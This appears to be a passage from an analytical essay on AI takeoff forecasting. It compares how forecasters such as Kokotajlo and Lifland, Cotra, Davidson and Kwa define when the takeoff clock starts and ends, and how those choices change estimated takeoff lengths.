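Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three ways of estimating the multiplier for SAR, which they set at 25. They first multiplied together the gains from each separate way SARs would help and got 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. The second method started from researchers who work 30 times as fast but have to share the same chips, then added the benefits of greater numbers and greater skill, which gave 26. The third started from a survey of five current or former employees of AI companies, who had estimated the effect of 30 fast copies of every colleague. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted their answers upwards to reach 24.

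The agreement between 26 and 24, which Kokotajlo and Lifland found surprising and took as support, is weaker evidence than it looks. Both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. That factor comes from asking eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the friends were wrong, both estimates are off by the same proportion and would still agree.

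The 19 years between SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher depend even more heavily on one guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an automated median researcher takes ten years' worth of human research in total and that SAR takes five more, so the total grows by half, from 10 to 15. They defined the next step as twice as large, so the total grows by half twice more, from 15 to about 34, a difference of 19 years. If SAR takes ten more years instead of five, the total doubles from 10 to 20 and then doubles twice more, to 80, so the next step takes 60 years. By the formula above, 60 human-years take about 11 months, while 19 take just under four.

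A few outside forecasters, recruited through the forecasting company FutureSearch, gave longer times than Kokotajlo and Lifland. Their median was 0.55 years rather than 0.3 for the stage from superhuman coder to SAR, and one year rather than 0.3 for the stage after SAR.

The objection is right that the lengths are too uncertain for anyone to plan around nine months from SAR rather than four or thirty. That doesn't mean takeoff will be slow. Bad guesses can err in either direction, and the model's large miss in November 2026 came from predicting too little acceleration. Better data probably won't settle the matter soon. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the parameters.

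### Measuring both ends in human units

A different problem is that the definition of ASI fixes the best human's position between the median professional and ASI. The AI Futures Project makes "much better than the best humans" precise by requiring ASI's lead over the best human to be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the median is at *m* and the best human at *t*, ASI is at *t* + 2(*t* − *m*). The distance from the median to ASI is 3(*t* − *m*), so the best human is always a third of the way along. If AI moves along this scale at a steady speed, starting the clock at the best human instead of the median shortens the takeoff by a third, whatever the field and however talented its people.

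The start and the end can be measured on one scale without circularity, but the position of the end then depends on how much people differ from one another. Someone who discovers that the best researchers are only slightly better than ordinary ones has to conclude that ASI is closer to the best human than they thought, although they have learned nothing about what machines can do beyond the human range. The forecast's time estimates have the same weakness, because the guess about the distance between the median researcher and the best one changed the estimate for the next stage from 19 years to 60.

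The choice of median also changes the endpoint. The April 2025 forecast used the actual median professional. The December model uses what the median professional would be if everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, had trained for the job. In the invented town of the previous section, the median mathematician scored 60, and the median adult with the same training might have scored 25. Suppose the best mathematician scores 100 and the scale continues upwards. ASI is then at 180 by the first definition and 250 by the second. An AI that starts level with the best mathematician and improves by ten points a year would reach ASI in eight years by the first definition and fifteen by the second.

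In its December model, the AI Futures Project measures these leads in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's abilities spread around the average. If the best person in a field is three standard deviations above the median, ASI is at nine. On the usual bell curve, about one person in nine quintillion would be that good, which is far more people than have ever lived. The project deals with this by imagining endless samples of people from parallel Earths. That works as a definition, but no survey of real researchers can show how much better a nine-standard-deviation researcher would be, or how long AI would take to reach that level.

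A forecaster could avoid part of the problem by choosing an endpoint that doesn't refer to a median, such as a specific scientific feat that no team of humans could achieve in a decade. That endpoint would be easier to keep fixed, but reaching it would be weaker evidence that AI was superhuman at everything else.

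## Starting at the research capacity of a company or a civilisation

A starting point for takeoff can compare AI with a group of people, as does an endpoint that no team of humans could reach in a decade. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world has about ten million working researchers. The pace of science depends much more on their combined output than on how good the best of them is. A collective baseline therefore starts the clock when the AIs in a company, or in the world, together produce as much research as a chosen group of humans, regardless of how skilled each AI is.

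Events at Anthropic give this view modest support. Lifland and colleagues kept the simulations that fit METR's findings, and in the typical one, AI's research taste only matches a median researcher's in September 2026. If that is right, progress sped up a good deal while AI was still well short of the best researchers. The support is only modest because the model had not predicted so large a speed-up.

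### A million mediocre researchers or one brilliant one

Ten researchers rarely get ten times as much done as one, because they duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that a group's useful labour grows with its headcount to the power of 0.6. Doubling the headcount then multiplies the labour by about 1.5, while doubling everyone's speed multiplies it by 2.

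By this rule, a company with 1,000 average researchers has about 63 times the labour of one average researcher working alone. Suppose one AI developer runs a million copies of a system that is a tenth as productive as an average researcher, while another can run only one copy of a system that is ten times as productive. If being more productive counts in the same way as being faster, the million copies together supply about 400 times the labour of an average researcher, and the single copy supplies 10 times. The million copies therefore supply more labour than the company, even though each is far less productive than any researcher there. The single copy may outperform the company's best researcher but supplies less labour than the company as a whole.

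But it could do so soon afterwards. Its developer needs only 22 copies to match the company, while the mediocre system's developer needs about 46,000. Which system matches the company first depends on how many copies each developer can run, and a top-expert baseline doesn't measure that.

The rule also assumes that enough mediocre work adds up to brilliant work, which isn't always true. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall that in 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players.

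AI research is probably less extreme than chess. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post on software engineering (SWE) by the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that a lot of current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so very fast engineers with middling taste could speed it up greatly. The same post describes a test in which AI tried to improve something that AI researchers had already optimised well. The AI made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. Extra copies with the same weakness might not have helped much.

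### What happens when the people leave

Adding up researchers' worth of labour is difficult when people and AIs work together. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, avoids the sum by asking how much a field would slow down if all the humans left. If progress with both humans and AIs is 100, the milestones are:

| Milestone | Progress the AIs would make alone | Cotra's estimate for AI research, April 2026 |
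|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | More than 0 | Within a couple of years |
| Parity | More than the humans would make without the AIs | About two years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | More than 100 | Within a year of parity |

Farm machinery shows that machines can be enormously valuable without being adequate. Farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without tractors and other machines, but the machines would produce nothing without farmers. Chess computers have already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a modern one.

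In April Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if the people left, AI agents would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. No company would test this, because it would lose nearly all its progress.

Earlier in the year Cotra had used a single threshold, which she called full automation of AI R&D. It is met when firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. The AIs alone would then score more than 75 on the table's scale, which she considers somewhat beyond parity. She calls the 25% arbitrary, but the exact figure may not matter much. Redwood Research gives a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028 and perhaps 26% for a much stricter version,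 in which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%.

Redwood Research reports that Cotra's median date for research parity was early 2030 and that its own median was early 2031. Applying the gaps in the table to Cotra's date puts adequacy around early 2028 and supremacy around early 2031.

Those dates already look late. Under the latest definition from Lifland and colleagues, a company has SAR when it would rather keep its AIs and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. The world's best team would presumably outdo the company's actual staff, so any company with SAR has also reached research parity. A forecast of SAR in 2027 therefore implies parity by 2027, at least two years before Cotra's April median. In November Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings gives superintelligence within a year.

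This definition of SAR compares one whole workforce with another, although the term sounds like an individual baseline. The top-expert clock and the collective clock are therefore closer together than their names suggest.

A weakness of parity is that it compares two losses without fixing the size of either. If losing the AIs would slow a field's progress by 95% and losing the humans would slow it by 90%, the field has reached parity, although the AIs alone would manage only a tenth of the current pace. The field would also be at parity if the losses were 30% and 20%, and the AIs alone could then keep up 80% of the pace. A takeoff that starts at parity could therefore begin slowly or very quickly.

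Redwood Research estimates that AI would take about 1.75 years to get from research parity to TED-AI if parity comes before 2035. The gap between its median dates for the two is longer, at 3.5 years, because each date allows for the chance of very long delays. ASI would come after TED-AI, so on this estimate a takeoff from research parity to ASI would last longer than 1.75 years.

### When AI adds as much as every human researcher

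MacAskill and Moorhouse define parity differently, and apply it to all research rather than AI research alone. They consider AI and human research efforts to be at parity when AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

A field could meet this condition before it reached even adequacy. A tool that doubles every scientist's productivity contributes at least as much as doubling the number of scientists, but it produces nothing without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe parity as the point at which AIs can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires, which is a far more demanding condition.

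Anthropic's research may already have passed the easier version. If AI makes its researchers ten times as fast, as Cotra tentatively estimates, that is equivalent to having about 46 times as many researchers by Davidson and Houlden's rule. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added. But if Tadepalli's estimate of a 1.3-times speed-up is right, AI is equivalent to about 55% more researchers, and Anthropic has not yet passed the easier version.

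The case for a fast takeoff from this starting point rests on how quickly AI effort grows. In early 2025, the computing power available to run AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and running a model of a given ability was becoming about ten times as efficient each year. At those rates, companies could run about 25 times as many AIs of the same ability each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

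MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, which is 2,400% a year divided by 4%. Comparing doublings gives a better sense of the difference. At these rates AI effort doubles 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles once in about 18 years, so AI effort grows roughly 80 times faster by this measure. That gap is still large enough for AI to go from matching human effort to far exceeding it within a few years.

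For the decade after parity, they give two scenarios. In the conservative one, training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, so AI effort grows fivefold a year. In the aggressive one, it keeps growing 25-fold. They picture a starting population of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, and it is easy to work out when that population would match larger groups of humans:

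| Human group | AI effort grows fivefold a year | AI effort grows 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| The world's 10 million researchers | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| All 8 billion people | 7.0 years | 3.5 years |

Using all of humanity as the baseline, instead of all researchers, would start the clock two to four years later. This calculation overstates humanity's research capacity, because it counts every person on Earth as an expert researcher.

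MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundredfold increase in research effort over a year would speed up progress only about thirtyfold, and they allow for ideas getting harder to find. Even so, their conservative scenario gives more than 300 years of technological progress in ten years. They accept that slow experiments and shortages of laboratory equipment would reduce this, but still expect at least a century's worth. Their figures concern technology in general, so they don't directly give the time to superintelligence.

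### Replacing every researcher at one company

Davidson and Houlden start from AI that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This is an easier standard than the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) of the AI 2027 forecast, because the systems only have to match the company's researchers on average.

The company now has 900 times as much research labour, but progress speeds up far less because the company's computing power for experiments has not grown. In Davidson and Houlden's simple model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by another 5.5, for a total of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers and other methods gave different estimates, mostly between 5 and 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median speed-up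 of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32.

The model then follows AI as it improves its own software while the company's computing power stays constant. Davidson and Houlden measure the result in years of progress at the recent overall pace:

| Progress achieved | Chance of achieving it within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

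Three years of progress took the field from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to ChatGPT.

The starting point accounts for much of this result. Davidson and Houlden assume that better software has supplied half of recent progress. If software improves six times as fast and computing power stays constant, a company gets three years of progress in one year without any further acceleration. Their range for the initial speed-up implies a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold. Ten years of progress in one year would take a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17% chance under the same range. Both probabilities are very close to the full model's results, so later acceleration in some simulations seems to roughly cancel out later slowdown in others.

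Progress accelerates after the start if software doubles more than once each time researchers double their total effort so far. Davidson and Houlden began with a measured value of 1.4 doublings for computer vision, raised it to 4 to account for better capabilities and other improvements, then lowered it in three steps to 1.2. With so many adjustments, their estimated 60% chance of acceleration is close to even.

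They also explain why they didn't choose a starting point that was easier or harder to reach. If the clock started when AI increased research labour tenfold, progress would still be fairly slow, and growth in computing power, which the model leaves out, would matter a lot before progress became fast. If it started at a 100,000-fold increase, much of the acceleration would already be over. They tested a version in which AI builds up gradually to their starting point and reached the same broad conclusion.

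Davidson and Houlden guess in a footnote that ASI, as defined in the AI 2027 forecast, might be about ten years of progress beyond their starting point. Combined with the results above, this gives roughly a one in five chance that the takeoff lasts about a year or less. The estimate assumes that nobody stops to check the AIs for safety or legal problems, which would lengthen the takeoff.

### Whether the clock would start too late

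If the group used as a baseline is large enough, AI might match it only after becoming superintelligent. In a Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues compare AGI with the median individual but ASI with a large group of experts, so the collective baseline marks the end of their takeoff. They also expect ASI to do the group's work at least ten times as fast, and would arguably also call an AI that only matched human experts across the board a form of superintelligence.

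Bostrom's civilisation baseline requires a single system that could match the combined intellect of humanity. Under the easier definition of ASI used here, such a system would very likely have become ASI earlier, which would make the takeoff interval negative.

For a large population of AIs, the answer depends on whether ASI means one copy or all the copies together. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. If the million mediocre copies from the earlier example count as one system, they might beat any individual at work that divides up well, such as checking every paper in a field for errors. But they could still lose to one brilliant person at work that is hard to divide, as Kasparov's opponents did, so they would fall short of ASI, which requires outperforming people at virtually every task. If each copy counts separately, each is far below that standard.

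The objection therefore rules out a civilisation baseline for a single system but not a company baseline. Redwood Research's 1.75 years to TED-AI and Davidson and Houlden's ten years of progress both leave plenty of takeoff to measure.

Including physical work delays the start much further. Cotra's other three milestones apply adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI production, meaning the chips, factories and power plants that AI needs. Redwood Research gives her median date for production parity as mid-2032, more than two years after research parity. Cotra expects AI to reach supremacy in research first, so humans would already be a hindrance in AI research when a clock based on production started. She expects AI to then learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need.

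A still stricter test is whether AIs could keep growing their own population if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI could pass this test soon, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks it may never pass. If Lee is right, a clock that starts only when AI is self-sufficient might never start, even if AI surpassed every human at every cognitive task.

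### Which year's humans

A collective baseline needs a fixed year, just as an individual one does. Without one, in an extreme example from Genewein and colleagues, people could match ASI at any task by building ASI and asking it to do the task. They therefore limit their expert groups to the technology of 2010.

They also consider a moving baseline, under which ASI arrives when adding a large group of humans to the AI makes virtually no difference to its performance. This is close to Cotra's supremacy. They reject the moving baseline because it could be much harder to reach. If people can use AI to increase their own abilities, they might still improve the AI's performance long after it has surpassed every unaided group.

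A rising baseline can greatly shorten the takeoff interval, even if AI improves at the same rate. Suppose that AI's research capacity grows by one OOM a year, that a human group is now two OOMs ahead, and that AI will reach ASI in five years. If the group's capacity stays fixed, AI crosses the baseline after two years and takeoff lasts three. If better tools raise the group's capacity by half an OOM a year, AI crosses the baseline after four years and takeoff lasts one. If they raise it by 0.7 OOMs a year, AI crosses the baseline after 6.7 years, 1.7 years after reaching ASI.

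Cotra's milestones differ in how much they depend on people's tools. Adequacy doesn't depend on them, because it only requires that AIs can make progress alone. Supremacy compares the AIs with people who have the latest AI, so its baseline changes as AI improves. Parity depends on which tools people keep when the AIs are removed, and Redwood Research's definition gives them AI from 2020. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs alone would make 50% of current progress, people with AI from 2020 would make 40%, and people with last year's AI would make 70%. The field would have reached parity by Redwood Research's definition, but not if people could keep last year's AI.

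The same choice arises when a company measures its pace of research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra believes the company has already crossed. To cross it, the company must be progressing twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be the plausible cause. Because that earlier pace is fixed, a company whose pace doubled every year would record speed-ups of 2, 4 and 8. If it compared each year with the one before, it would record 2 every time and might conclude that nothing was changing.

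The fixed period should also come before AI helped much with research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* that METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Researchers were already using AI to write code by then, so the comparison may understate the total speed-up from AI. LEAP's standard of a 2025 professional has the same drawback, but a 2010 baseline avoids it.

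A fixed baseline is better for timing a takeoff, but a company can't use it to decide whether to keep its researchers. That decision depends on whether people using the latest AI do better than the AI alone, and they might still do better for years after AI has overtaken the researchers of 2010.

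## Parity on most tasks or on all tasks

A company may keep its researchers because they still do a small part of the work better than AI. So even when everyone agrees on the human baseline, the start of the clock can move by years depending on coverage, the share of tasks on which AI must match people.

One reason to start at "most tasks" is that AI could have enormous economic effects while still failing at many tasks. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson, co-author of the software study in the previous section, roughly estimated that AI able to do a fifth of human labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year. The world produced about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that paid for labour. The other reason is that a single hard task can't delay the start of a "most tasks" clock, whereas the slowest occupation can delay LEAP's.

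The argument for "all" is that people go on limiting the pace of progress until there is nothing left that only they can do.

### What the last human tasks hold back

Davidson's simplest case shows how strong this limit is. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and produces at least as much on each as people did. The people who did those tasks move to the other half, so every remaining task has twice as many workers, and total output doubles. By the same reasoning, if AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks, output grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*).

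Output can rise further if AIs produce more than people did on the tasks they take over. How much this helps depends on how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. With Davidson's best guess about that, the most that unlimited numbers of AIs could achieve is the cube of the minimum:

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum increase in output | Maximum increase |
|---|---|---|
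| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

In the minimum case, automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies output by ten, and automating the next nine percentage points multiplies it by ten again. A clock that starts at 50% automation therefore starts well before most of the speed-up. At 100% the formula no longer applies, because people have no tasks left to concentrate on. Output then depends on how many AIs the world can run.

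The calculation assumes that people can switch tasks immediately. If AI replaces accountants who can't do any of the remaining jobs, those jobs gain no workers, and output doesn't rise where every task is essential. The assumption is more reasonable inside an AI company, where a programmer who no longer has to write code can plan experiments instead.

The simplest case also leaves out machines and buildings. Davidson's full model includes them, and his "wild guess" was that unlimited AIs able to do every cognitive task would raise world output only about sixfold if nobody built more equipment. Research on computer hardware would speed up about a hundredfold. The larger numbers in the table therefore can't describe the whole economy in the short run. They also overstate the case for "all", because other bottlenecks remain once the last human one is gone. For research on AI software, the main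 remaining bottleneck is computing power for experiments.

### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is the main example of a forecast with an early start. Its clock starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and stops at 100%. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and take less than a year. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in manual jobs, such as working out why a boiler has failed, but not the physical work. There must also be enough computing power to run AIs in place of everyone who does those tasks.

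Davidson called the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, that had little to do with its general ability. By 50% it might already be transforming the world, which would be too late to start timing the transformation. The weights also need a fixed year. Most people in 1700 worked on farms, and machines now do most of that work, so by the weights of 1700 automation passed 50% long ago without coming close to 100%.

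The model divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was four OOMs, or 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. The evidence was thin and pointed in different directions:

- GPT-3's training used about 300 times as much computing power as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance, which suggests about five OOMs.
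- Extrapolating from the relationship between human brain size and IQ suggests about two.
- Splitting a job between a person and an AI is awkward, so an AI that can usefully do part of a job may be close to doing all of it. This suggests a shorter distance.
- Some tasks take months to complete, and AI may need far more training to learn them than to learn tasks that take seconds. This suggests more than five.

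The speed depends on how much people invest in AI and how much AI itself contributes. Davidson's estimate changed a lot as he added these factors:

| What the estimate includes | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Growing human investment, in a simple model | About 8 years |
| The same, with more of the practical bottlenecks | About 12 years |
| AI's own contribution to research and the economy | About 5 years |
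| Uncertainty about the inputs, which lowers the typical distance to 3.3 OOMs | About 4 years |
| The possibility that AI R&D is easier to automate than other work | About 3 years |

The final median takeoff time, from 10,000 simulations, was 2.9 years. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson then adjusted for what the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in ability and delays in putting AI to use. His own median was still three years, but he widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

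If the clock instead starts when AI can do 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research and stops when it can do all of them, the median is 4.3 years. AI may well automate research before other work. In that case, by the time it can do 20% of tasks across the economy, it will already be doing most of the research, and progress will already be fast. A starting point of "20% of tasks" therefore has to specify which tasks.

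Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Davidson expected AI to go from matching professionals at all cognitive tasks to superintelligence in less than a year. Human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of AI software about once a year. Full parity would increase the research labour more than tenfold, so the next doubling might take a month or less. He expected superintelligence within a year even if slow experiments or training runs lasting several months caused delays. Combining the two estimates gives a takeoff of between three and four years if the clock starts at 20%, compared with less than one year if it starts at 100%.

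### Inputs that events have overtaken

Several of the numbers Davidson used in 2023 now look out of date. He chose a cautious figure for the algorithms used to train AI, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa assumed that efficiency was growing fivefold a year, or doubling about every five months, and that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 13 each year, or 1.1 OOMs. At that pace, four OOMs would take 3.6 years even if AI never sped research up any further, compared with eight years in Davidson's simple model without help from AI.

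The starting position has changed too. Davidson estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and he discarded simulations in which it could already automate more than 5% of research. Kwa estimated that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI R&D by January 2026. If that is right, a clock set to start at 20% of AI R&D tasks was already running by then. Kwa describes these inputs as educated guesses based on other models and on asking around, so they are much weaker evidence than measurements.

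The largest training run Davidson knew of used 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. He doubted that 300 times the effective compute of the best systems of the time would be enough for AI to do 20% of tasks. At Kwa's rates, an increase of that size takes about 27 months, so AI has probably passed that point, although nobody has measured what share of the world's cognitive tasks it could now take over.

Davidson's median estimate of the training needed for full parity, 10³⁶ calculations using 2020 algorithms, is harder to check. When he reran the model with a median of 10³¹, takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full parity moved from 2043 to 2033. Even that run gave only a 20% chance of full parity by the middle of 2028, whereas Lifland and colleagues now give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. Their forecast doesn't prove his wrong, but the lower requirement seems closer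 to what has happened since.

Most of these changes point to a faster takeoff than Davidson's median, but one points to a slower takeoff. Many of his fastest simulations relied on companies quickly devoting a larger share of the world's AI chips to a single training run. He thought there was room for this one-time increase to add three or four OOMs in 2023 but only one or two by 2030.

After METR's findings at Anthropic, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI is already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. Scores on a broad index of AI ability had risen by about two years' worth of progress, and he had not expected that to produce so much extra research labour. But he only slightly changed his view of what the extra labour can achieve. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that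 more labour barely helps, but not against the more moderate view that limited computing power will eventually cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson still thinks progress may or may not keep accelerating after full automation, so his old estimate of less than a year from parity to superintelligence deserves less confidence than the finding that research has sped up.

### Why a late start shortens the interval so much

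In Davidson's simulations, AI's contribution made progress from 20% to 100% about 2.5 times as fast. A model simple enough to solve by hand gives the same answer. Let *f* be the fraction of the distance that remains, so that *f* is 1 when AI can do no tasks and 0 when it can do them all. If AI never helps with research, progress is steady and the remaining fraction takes *f* units of time. If AI does help, the speed is 1/*f* by the bottleneck formula, because people do only a fraction *f* of the work. A small step of length d*f* then takes time *f* d*f*, and adding up the steps from *f* down to 0 gives a total time of *f*²/2.

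The last column below turns the units into years by using Davidson's estimate that the journey from 20% would take 12 years without AI's help:

| Start of the clock | Fraction remaining | Time without AI's help | Time with AI's help | In years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of tasks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| 50% of tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.9 |
| 80% of tasks | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Starting at 80% instead of 20% cuts the remaining distance to a quarter and the time to a sixteenth.

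This result assumes that the speed of progress is inversely proportional to *f*, the share of tasks people still do. For that to hold, research must depend on labour alone, people must switch tasks at once, ideas must not get harder to find, and each equal step in effective compute must automate the same number of tasks. If research also depends on computing power for experiments, and the two count equally, as in Cotra's square-root model, the speed rises only with the square root of 1/*f*. A quarter of the distance then takes an eighth of the time instead of a sixteenth. If the speed rises with the cube of 1/*f*, as in the maximum case above, it takes 1/256 of the time.

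The intervals in the table also end at full parity rather than superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives half a year after parity, the three intervals become 5.3, 2.4 and 0.8 years, and the longest is less than seven times the shortest. The later the clock starts, the larger the fraction of the interval that falls after parity, when the share of human tasks AI can do can no longer measure progress.

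The simple model is least believable at the end. On the same scale, the final 1% of tasks would take under seven hours, because in the model research speed approaches infinity as the tasks left for people run out.

### When the last task never comes

In Kwa's model, by contrast, the share of AI R&D that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. A clock that starts only when AI can do every task would therefore never start. Kwa used 99% instead, and the median simulation reached it in 2032.

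Kwa wanted a simpler and more cautious version of the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. One cautious choice was to assume that extra AI work on automated tasks can't make up for any shortage of human work on the others. The gain in labour is then exactly 1/(1 − *x*), the minimum in Davidson's case, so at 99% automation researchers' labour is multiplied by 100. In most simulations, research output reaches between 300 and 3,000 times today's level by 2035. A model that always needs some human work can therefore still produce extremely fast progress, which weakens the case for waiting to start the clock until AI can do everything.

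The start date also depends on how close to "all" the threshold is. On Kwa's curve, cutting the human share from 10% to 1% takes about as much additional effective compute as cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. Each cut requires between 1.5 and 4.2 OOMs, depending on how easily gains in ability turn into automation. At the pace Kwa assumed for January 2026, each would take between 16 months and almost four years. Progress would be faster by then, but a forecaster who chooses 99.9% instead of 99% could still start the clock noticeably later.

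In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105%, so AI passes 100% on a definite date. Kwa found the 105% somewhat arbitrary. No evidence yet settles how the curve ends, so the date when AI can do "all" tasks depends partly on which curve the modeller chooses.

The 2032 date also needs some care, because Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, didn't put much weight on the exact date, and meant it to forecast the automation of research rather than the time from there to superintelligence. The model also fits METR's later findings badly. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress from those findings, but the model gives research labour so little weight that this speed-up would take at least 4.5 times the labour. By the bottleneck formula, AI would then have automated at least 78% of the work, or about 92% with mid-range settings, while Kwa's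 guess for January was 25% to 50%.

Either automation rose extraordinarily fast during 2026 or labour matters more than Kwa assumed. If automation rose that fast, AI could reach 99% long before 2032. If labour matters more, the date might move much less, because Kwa found that changing the weight on labour shifted the date only modestly.

### All tasks or all jobs

Forecasts of when machines will outperform people at "all" work can differ widely depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others, chosen at random, estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their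 combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can already do every job, or very nearly. The 69-year gap between the survey's answers for all tasks and all jobs therefore probably comes mainly from how the survey asked the two questions, and it is not a good estimate of how long AI will take to get from one to the other.

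Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, the second group considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They may have still had a job that is especially hard to automate in mind when they answered. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

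An even smaller change of wording moved the dates considerably. Half the respondents named the years by which the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the others gave the chance of success by fixed years. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The form of the question could therefore easily account for a difference of a decade or two between "most" and "all" in a survey like this.

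The survey also asked how soon after AI could do every task it would become vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 10% and 75%, counting from when AI could do *most* professions as well as a *typical* person. Starting from a much later point should make superintelligence within two years more likely, but the median was 10% in both surveys. This suggests that people answering such questions don't adjust much for the starting point, though it doesn't prove inconsistency, because the surveys had different respondents and slightly different endpoints.

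No newer results seem to be available. Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey were coming soon, but the FAQ was still the latest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026.

### Which stubborn tasks matter

If the clock starts only when AI matches humans on nearly all tasks, a single skill that improves slowly can delay it. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the model used by Lifland and colleagues by splitting research taste into two skills. One is judging whether an improvement found in a small experiment will hold in a large one. Researchers can check this by running the large experiment, so AI can learn it fairly easily. The other is judging whether a better score reflects a real improvement, which is much harder to check. In this version of the model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the same rate, but 20 months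 later, in February 2029, if the second improves a sixth as fast.

But the takeoff interval doesn't shrink by all of those 20 months. Recognising real improvements is part of AI research, so weakness at it also delays superintelligence, and the interval could even get longer.

A weakness in family therapy wouldn't slow AI research, because researchers don't need a therapist to build a better model. If superintelligence means outperforming humans at "virtually every cognitive task", and therapy is one of the few exceptions this allows, then waiting for AI to match therapists would start the clock later without delaying superintelligence. The measured takeoff would be shorter even though AI hadn't improved any faster.

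The two sides' arguments are therefore strongest for different tasks. For AI R&D, there is good reason to require parity on nearly all tasks, since the remaining human work can limit the whole process. In the rest of the economy, it makes more sense to require parity on most tasks, because an unautomated job may have very little to do with how fast AI is improving. Even for AI R&D, the requirement should probably not cover every task. If people did only 1% of the work, they could still be a serious bottleneck, but research labour would already be 100 times as productive as it was without AI.

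## Human ability at any price, or at the price of a human

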